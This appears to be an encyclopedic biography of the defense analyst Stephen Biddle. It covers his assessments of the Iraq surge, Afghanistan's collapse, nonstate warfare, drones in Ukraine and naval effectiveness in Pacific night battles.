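The failure of earlier tribal revolts suggests that the Awakening alone was not enough. Several Sunni tribes had turned against al Qaeda between 2004 and early 2006, but the Americans offered too little protection, and al Qaeda killed or intimidated the tribes' leaders. In 2007 enough American troops were nearby to keep the defectors alive. The defectors in turn stopped shooting at Americans and told them who the remaining insurgents were and where they hid.

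The cleansing explanation fit the evidence worst. Violence did not reliably end when neighborhoods became homogeneous, because the militias moved on to attack the next district. Biddle had predicted in his July 2007 testimony that cleansing would only shift the killing to the edges of the cleansed areas. His correct prediction counts in his favor, but it also means that he already had a view on this explanation before he tested it.

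Biddle and his co-authors concluded that the surge and the Awakening were both necessary, but that neither was sufficient. Iraq therefore gave no reason, they argued, to expect the same methods to work in a country with no equivalent of the Awakening.

The date of the Sunni revolt in Anbar is the hardest fact to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. A White House official who visited the province around the start of November 2006 found that Sunnis there had already turned against al Qaeda, according to the Washington Examiner, and Bush did not announce the reinforcements until January. The paper's best answer is that the brigade in Ramadi, Anbar's capital, had already moved into small outposts in the city, so the tribes there had the kind of protection that the surge later spread. That makes American protection important but the extra brigades less so, at least in Anbar. The earlier revolts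 are also an imperfect comparison because Sunni Arabs had stronger reasons to seek American help in late 2006 than in 2004. Hoffman and Crowther write that by then they had realized they were losing the war.

*International Security* published two critical letters in its spring 2013 issue. John Hagan, Joshua Kaiser and Anna Hanson defended the cleansing explanation, and Jon Lindsay and Austin Long questioned how much the American reinforcement had added. Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro replied in the same issue and stood by their conclusion. That May, they answered a separate review on the H-Diplo forum.

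The incident data can't fully settle the dispute with Hagan and colleagues. Coalition soldiers recorded what they saw or heard about, and they were more likely to miss a militia murdering its neighbors than an attack on themselves. This gap matters most when testing a theory about sectarian murder. But troops who moved into neighborhoods during the surge should have noticed more of the violence there, so the recorded fall is probably real.

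The Army's official history, *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War* by Rayburn, Sobchak and colleagues, also credits both causes. It calls the American decision to support the Awakening one of the war's major turning points and traces the revolt partly to al Qaeda's brutality. General Raymond Odierno, who commanded the ground forces during the surge, commissioned it, so it is not an independent check.

### Leaving Iraq

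From 2008 on, Biddle argued that if former enemies in Iraq had stopped fighting because American troops stood between them, the troops could not safely leave soon. He often compared Iraq to Bosnia and Kosovo. In November 2010 he was in Baghdad again, as co-author of a report that assessed the joint campaign plan for US headquarters. The last American troops left in December 2011.

Biddle told The Washington Times that leaving Iraq then was a mistake. Judging by the Balkans, he said, the United States should have kept about 80,000 troops there, half the surge force, though about 20,000 was the most that was politically possible. The Pentagon had wanted 3,000 to 6,000, and Iraq would not give even that smaller force immunity from its courts. He thought Iraqi leaders privately wanted a sizable American force but feared the followers of the anti-American cleric Muqtada al-Sadr. In his view, Washington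 had made matters worse by standing aside while Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki formed a government that depended on Sadr.

He saw a serious danger that Iraq would unravel, but said the most likely single outcome was "a Shiite Saddam Hussein in two or three years" rather than a return to civil war. He was right about Maliki, who, according to Rayburn and colleagues, hollowed out the army and alienated the Sunnis after 2011. But the civil war came back too. The Islamic State, the successor to al Qaeda in Iraq, routed the Iraqi army in 2014, and American forces returned less than three years after leaving.

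On June 23, 2014, two weeks after Mosul fell, Biddle and the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge sent a memorandum titled "Assessing Options for Iraq" to Susan Rice, the national security adviser, and her deputy, Antony Blinken. He testified on the same question in July. He and Shapiro later argued in the press that the United States could contain the Islamic State but not destroy it at an acceptable cost. Their argument looks too pessimistic about territory, since Iraqi and Syrian forces with American air support had retaken everything the group held there by 2019, though the group survived underground.

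Biddle also sat on the Defense Policy Board, a panel of outsiders that advises the secretary of defense. The Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies does not say when he served.

### Kabul, 2009

Petraeus took over Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East and Central Asia, in the fall of 2008. He ordered a review of the whole region, again led by McMaster, and Biddle worked on it in Washington as a senior adviser. The following summer Biddle went to Kabul to work on a review for McChrystal, the new commander in Afghanistan. About a dozen outside experts took part in the Kabul review, including Anthony Cordesman and Frederick and Kimberly Kagan.

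McChrystal signed the report on August 30, 2009, and the *Washington Post* published it three weeks later. He warned that unless the coalition regained the initiative within 12 months, defeating the insurgents might become impossible. He wanted a strategy focused on protecting the population, and he asked separately for about 40,000 more troops. In December President Obama said he would send 30,000 and start bringing them home in July 2011.

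The team's job was to say how the war might succeed. Speaking for himself in "Is It Worth It?" (*The American Interest*, July/August 2009) and before the Senate on September 16, Biddle argued that the war was worth fighting, but only barely. The United States had two main interests, denying al Qaeda a base and keeping chaos in Afghanistan from spreading into Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. He thought the second mattered more. But neither interest was certain to suffer if the war failed, and the war would be long and expensive. That November, in "Is There a Middle Way?" (*The New Republic*), he criticized half measures in Afghanistan as he had in Iraq.

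Outside experts with this kind of access have drawn criticism. An adviser who helps write a strategy and then judges it in public has a stake in it, and readers can't check what the adviser learned from secret briefings. In December 2012 Rajiv Chandrasekaran reported in the *Washington Post* that the Kagans had spent much of a year with Petraeus in Kabul on think-tank salaries while they argued publicly about the war. Frederick Kagan replied that he had not wanted to profit from it. Biddle's stays were shorter, but the objection applies to him too. The best evidence of his independence is that he told Congress in July 2007 that the surge would probably fail, three months after he helped write the report behind Petraeus's plan.

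### The collapse of the Afghan army

By 2013 American troops were leaving and the Afghan army was taking over the fighting. In "Ending the War in Afghanistan" (*Foreign Affairs*, September/October 2013), Biddle predicted a stalemate that would last only as long as the US Congress paid for the Afghan army, which cost billions of dollars a year. He expected Congress to tire of paying before the Taliban gave up. He argued that Washington should either seriously try to negotiate a settlement, with real concessions to the Taliban, or cut its losses and leave, and he called drifting between the two "failure on the installment plan".

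The stalemate lasted about as he described, though the Taliban slowly gained ground. In February 2020 the Trump administration agreed with the Taliban to withdraw by May 2021. On November 20, three days after the Pentagon announced a cut to 2,500 troops, Biddle testified to the House Armed Services Committee. He said that so small a force could not change the military balance much and was mainly useful as something to trade in negotiations. Withdrawing it without getting anything in return, he said, would weaken the Afghan government's bargaining position.

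President Biden withdrew the troops anyway. The Taliban captured their first provincial capital on August 6, 2021, and entered Kabul on August 15. At the end of August, Biddle and the political scientist Yuri Zhukov explained the collapse in the *Washington Post* as a kind of contagion. They argued that a soldier will hold a position if he expects the units on either side of him to hold theirs. Once he expects them to surrender, fighting on is likely to get him killed for nothing, so each surrender makes the next more likely. In their account, the American departure changed those expectations across the country at once.

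From 2013, Biddle correctly argued that the Afghan army could not outlast American support. He expected Congress to trigger the collapse by cutting funding, but Congress was still paying when the army fell apart after a president decided to end the mission. He also expected the army to fail slowly, but it collapsed in days. Contagion explains the speed, though he and Zhukov offered that explanation only after Kabul had fallen.

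## University posts and later research, 2012–2026

In 2012 Biddle left his full-time job at the Council on Foreign Relations to become a professor of political science and international affairs at George Washington University, but he stayed on at the Council as an adjunct senior fellow. He told Saada, Thotli and colleagues (2025) on the student podcast *Office Hours @ TMP* that he had loved working at the Council but that it gave him no systematic way to teach. Columbia University dates his time on the Defense Policy Board to 2009–2011, before the move.

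In the fall of 2018 he moved to Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA), where he had taught as an adjunct from 2005 to 2012. He directs its concentration in international security and diplomacy, and his courses include one on methods of defense analysis, which covers combat models like those he ran at IDA in the early 1980s. In May 2025 SIPA's graduating class voted to give its teaching award to him and one other professor, according to Columbia SIPA's page *Stephen Biddle*. The University of North Carolina had given him a prize for graduate teaching in 2001.

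Since 1997, Biddle and the Columbia political scientist Richard Betts have directed the Summer Workshop on the Analysis of Military Operations and Strategy (SWAMOS). The two-week workshop has met at Cornell University in recent years. The Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies says the workshop aims to teach young scholars a subject that graduate programs seldom offer. The institute's *Nineteenth Annual SWAMOS* lists Daryl Press, who disputed Biddle's account of the Gulf War in 1997, among the 2015 speakers.

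At George Washington, Biddle wrote about why American efforts to train foreign armies often disappoint. "Building Security Forces and Stabilizing Nations" (2017) and "Small Footprint, Small Payoff" (2018, with Julia MacDonald and Ryan Baker) treat this as a principal-agent problem. The United States pays a partner to fight for American goals, but the partner has its own. A ruler who fears his generals, for example, may use the aid to buy their loyalty. American trainers may see this, but they can rarely make a believable threat to leave.

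### *Nonstate Warfare*

Biddle's second major book, *Nonstate Warfare* (2021), is also about how internal politics shapes armies. He argued that states and nonstate actors (armed groups other than government armies, such as militias, guerrilla forces and warlords' followings) belong on a single scale from guerrilla to conventional fighting, and that many nonstate actors now fight more conventionally than some states do. Most soldiers and scholars assume instead that nonstate actors fight as guerrillas and states fight conventionally.

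He called one end of the scale "Fabian," after the Roman general who wore Hannibal down by refusing battle. Purely Fabian fighters never defend ground but scatter, hide among civilians and hurt the enemy until it gives up. Armies at the "Napoleonic" end mass in the open and fight decisive battles for territory. Almost nobody fights in either pure form. Modern weapons destroy a massed force, but a force that never holds anything lets the enemy go where it likes. The most effective methods therefore lie in the middle, as does the modern system, which combines dispersion, cover and stubborn defense.

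As in *Military Power*, those methods require capable subordinates whom the leader trusts. A warlord can't safely train and arm lieutenants who are also his rivals, because one with skilled men and missiles may turn on him. Leaders can do so safely in a group with formal offices, regular pay and rules for replacing them. Biddle's other variable is what the group stands to lose. Its factions have reason to accept central control if defeat would destroy them all, but when less is at stake, each is more likely to protect its own position.

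So a group with mature institutions that is fighting for survival should fight much like a state's army, while a group without such institutions should fall short even if a foreign sponsor arms it well. Biddle compared this theory with two other explanations, weapons and tribal culture. He tested it on Hezbollah in Lebanon, the Mahdi Army in Iraq, the Somali National Alliance, the forces in Croatia's war of independence and the Viet Cong. For each, he used his assessment of the group's institutions and stakes to predict its place on the scale, then compared that with how it had fought.

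Hezbollah's war with Israel in the summer of 2006 is the clearest case. Biddle and Jeffrey Friedman had already studied the war for the Army in *The 2006 Lebanon Campaign and the Future of Warfare* (September 2008), using 36 interviews with Israeli participants. Hezbollah had a governing council, salaried staff, schools, hospitals and seats in parliament. When Israel killed Hezbollah's leader in 1992, the council chose a successor within days. An Israeli victory in southern Lebanon would have threatened Hezbollah's home base. The theory therefore places Hezbollah well to the conventional side of the midpoint.

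Hezbollah fought that way. At an outpost called Shaked, near the border, its fighters stayed in their dug-in positions and exchanged fire with Israeli tanks and infantry for more than 12 hours, until Israeli fire destroyed them. Elsewhere they counterattacked. Most wore uniforms, and few civilians remained on the main battlefields. But Hezbollah also used a Fabian method, firing about 4,000 rockets into Israel, mostly to put pressure on its government. Biddle and Friedman calculated that Hezbollah inflicted more Israeli casualties per fighter than any of the Arab states had in the wars of 1956, 1967, 1973 and 1982.

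The Mahdi Army was also a Shiite militia with Iranian weapons, but it was much more loosely organized than Hezbollah, and it suffered heavy losses when it tried to hold parts of Najaf in 2004. If Iranian weapons explained Hezbollah's performance, the two militias should have fought more alike.

The Army historian Matt Matthews gives a different explanation for Israel's trouble in *We Were Caught Unprepared* (2008). He argues that the Israeli army had spent years policing the Palestinian territories and had let its training for large battles slip. This is a serious objection to using Israeli casualties to measure Hezbollah's skill, but it weakens Biddle's main claim less, because poor Israeli training doesn't explain why Hezbollah's men chose to stay and defend hilltops.

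The book's harder problem is measuring how mature a militia's institutions are, because a scholar who knows how well the militia fought can easily let that influence the judgment. The 36 interviews don't help much, because Israeli soldiers could describe what Hezbollah did in battle but not how its leaders made decisions.

### Drones and the war in Ukraine

In "Back in the Trenches" (*Foreign Affairs*, September/October 2023), Biddle argued that drones and other new tools had not revolutionized war in Ukraine. He gave shorter versions of the argument in Military Times and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Academic Webinar* (2023). In the war's first year, Russia lost between half and 96 percent of its prewar tanks, depending on the estimate, and Ukraine lost somewhat more than half. In 1943, Germany lost 113 percent of the tanks it had owned that January. Ukrainian artillery was inflicting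 about eight casualties per hundred shells, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First, which he read as a steady increase. Attacks still broke through shallow defenses and failed against deep ones.

The figure of eight is based on the assumption that artillery caused 85 percent of Russian casualties, which is no longer true. According to the best current figure, from ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*, drones cause 80 percent of casualties in Ukraine.

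Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote a review of *Military Power* in 2005, makes the strongest case for a revolution. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Autonomous Ukraine*, he says that millions of drones, used for strikes and surveillance, are "fundamentally transforming" how countries fight. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, doubts that drones will stay dominant, because countermeasures are developing quickly. Melcher (2026) thinks the revolution is in how fast Ukraine adapts, and that drones are no more revolutionary than anti-tank missiles were.

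Biddle's 2023 numbers can't be used to rebut Horowitz, because they describe a war in which shells caused most of the deaths. His broader test, whether attackers can still take ground from a poorly prepared defender, is still fair. In November 2025 he told Saada and colleagues that defenders can't afford to shoot down cheap drones with expensive long-range missiles and so need huge numbers of cheap, short-range weapons. He did not return to the question of a revolution in warfare.

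### Two battles in the Solomon Islands

Biddle's theory of land war depends heavily on cover, and there is very little at sea. He and John Severini, a doctoral student at Georgetown University, therefore asked how much skill matters in naval battles. In "Military Effectiveness and Naval Warfare" (*Security Studies*, 2024), they compared large numbers of land and naval battles. The naval battles were quicker and more one-sided, and they depended more on ships and weapons, but these did not explain all the results.

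Datasets of that kind contain little information about training or command. For "Technology, Behavior, and Effectiveness in Naval Warfare" (*International Security*, winter 2025/26), Severini and Biddle chose two night battles that the US Navy fought against Japan in the same part of the Pacific, 15 months apart. In both battles, Japan had better torpedoes but no radar.

| | Savo Island, August 1942 | Cape Saint George, November 1943 |
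|---|---|---|
| Ships | 17 Allied, 8 Japanese | 5 American, 5 Japanese |
| Allied advantage in tonnage | More than 85 percent | About 26 percent |
| Who detected the enemy first | Japanese lookouts | American radar operators |
| Ships sunk | 4 Allied, 0 Japanese | 0 American, 3 Japanese |

At Savo Island, two American destroyers stood guard outside the sound where the Allied fleet lay. Their radar could in principle detect a warship about 19,300 yards away. Lookouts on the Japanese flagship, using large night binoculars, saw one of the destroyers, the *Blue*, at 10,900 yards. The Japanese held their fire and slipped past the *Blue*, whose crew didn't notice them even when they were within 5,000 yards.

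The radar was working, since the *Blue* had picked up Japanese bombers at 27,000 yards. But its operators had been watching the sky for two days and had little practice at telling a ship's echo from an island's. If they had spotted the Japanese ships, the Allied cruisers would have had at least 45 minutes' warning, and a well-trained crew needed three to six minutes to reach its battle stations.

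Because the cruisers lacked the warning, the Japanese caught them split into separate groups, with some gun turrets half manned and no battle plan. The cruisers' British commander, Victor Crutchley, was away at a conference. He had left an American captain in charge without telling the other captains, and the American was asleep. Over the 33-minute battle, 32 Japanese eight-inch guns fired 1,020 shells, about 32 each, and 44 Allied eight-inch guns fired 107, between two and three each.

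By late 1943 each American destroyer in the squadron at Cape Saint George had a combat information center, where trained crewmen combined radar, radio and sonar reports into one picture for the captain. Captain Arleigh Burke had rehearsed his orders with his ships. His squadron found the Japanese by radar, fired 15 torpedoes from just under 6,000 yards and turned away. The Japanese flagship's crew saw the Americans only moments before the torpedoes struck. Japan's torpedoes could travel 22,000 yards at 50 knots, but its crews could not aim them at ships their lookouts had not seen.

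Severini and Biddle also analyzed a counterfactual version of the Battle of Savo Island, as Biddle had done with 73 Easting. They kept the ships the same and corrected the Allied mistakes. In this version, all eight Japanese ships sank in under 15 minutes, and the Allies lost two cruisers instead of four. But a Japanese fleet 50 percent heavier would have won even without the Allied mistakes.

This shows how much the outcome depended on Allied behavior, but not which mistake mattered most. In his simulations of 73 Easting, Biddle had changed only a few things per run. Here he and Severini simultaneously united the squadron, moved the guard ships, issued orders in advance and had the radar operators perform perfectly. They also assumed that Crutchley acted on a report of the approaching Japanese, although historians still dispute whether he received it.

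The comparison between the battles has a similar weakness. Severini and Biddle say that technology varied little between them, but the radar sets they list differed. The guard ships at Savo Island searched with SC sets, whose beam was 30 degrees wide. Burke's destroyers had SG sets, with a beam of 5.6 degrees and a maplike display that the older sets lacked. A narrow beam makes it much easier to tell a ship from a nearby island. Only one Allied ship at Savo Island had an SG set, and it was in the eastern group, away from the fighting. Better equipment therefore probably explains some of the improvement that Severini and Biddle credit to training.

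Burke also had advantages that Crutchley lacked. He knew the Japanese were coming, he was waiting on their route, and he fought in open water. Because Severini and Biddle chose two extreme results, their cases may make behavior look more important than it is in an ordinary battle. They acknowledge that a handful of cases can't settle how far skill offsets better or more numerous ships.

The failure at Savo Island is hard to explain by equipment alone, since Japanese lookouts with binoculars beat working radar that night. *The Importance of the Battle of Savo Island* (Severini and Biddle 2026) warns that the US Navy could repeat the mistake with autonomous drone wingmen and AI target recognition if it assumes that having them means being able to use them.

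### China's shipyards and the Iran war

Severini and Biddle (2026) point out in *The Limits of Naval Technology Alone* that the US Navy has far more operational experience than China's, which last fought in 1988. But Chinese crews could learn during a war, as American crews did after Savo Island, and China can build ships much faster than the United States can.

In "Does America Face a 'Ship Gap' with China?" (*Foreign Affairs*, March 19, 2025), Biddle and the naval analyst Eric Labs had argued that comparisons of the US and Chinese fleets should consider not only how many ships each side has now but also how many each could build during a long war. Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled navy sinks two enemy ships for every one it loses. If it builds five ships a year and loses five, its fleet stays the same size and it sinks ten enemy ships. If the enemy builds 20 a year, its fleet still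 grows by ten. Skill helps most early in such a war, before shipbuilding has had time to change the balance.

Biddle's recent comments on other wars are mostly about bargaining. He told Saada and colleagues that a war ends only when both sides prefer the terms on offer to more fighting. He thought that Vladimir Putin was counting on Ukraine's supporters to tire, and that a believable American promise of continued aid therefore mattered more than any particular weapon.

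In March 2026 he and Betts published "The Price of Strategic Incoherence in Iran" in *Foreign Affairs*. According to Columbia SIPA, they argued that the American war with Iran could be justified only if its strategy matched its purpose. Biddle had applied much the same standard to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but had accepted that a reasonable person could favor continuing to fight them. He was harsher about Iran. In an interview published on March 30, he discussed the strategic and moral danger of a president running an ill-considered war of choice.
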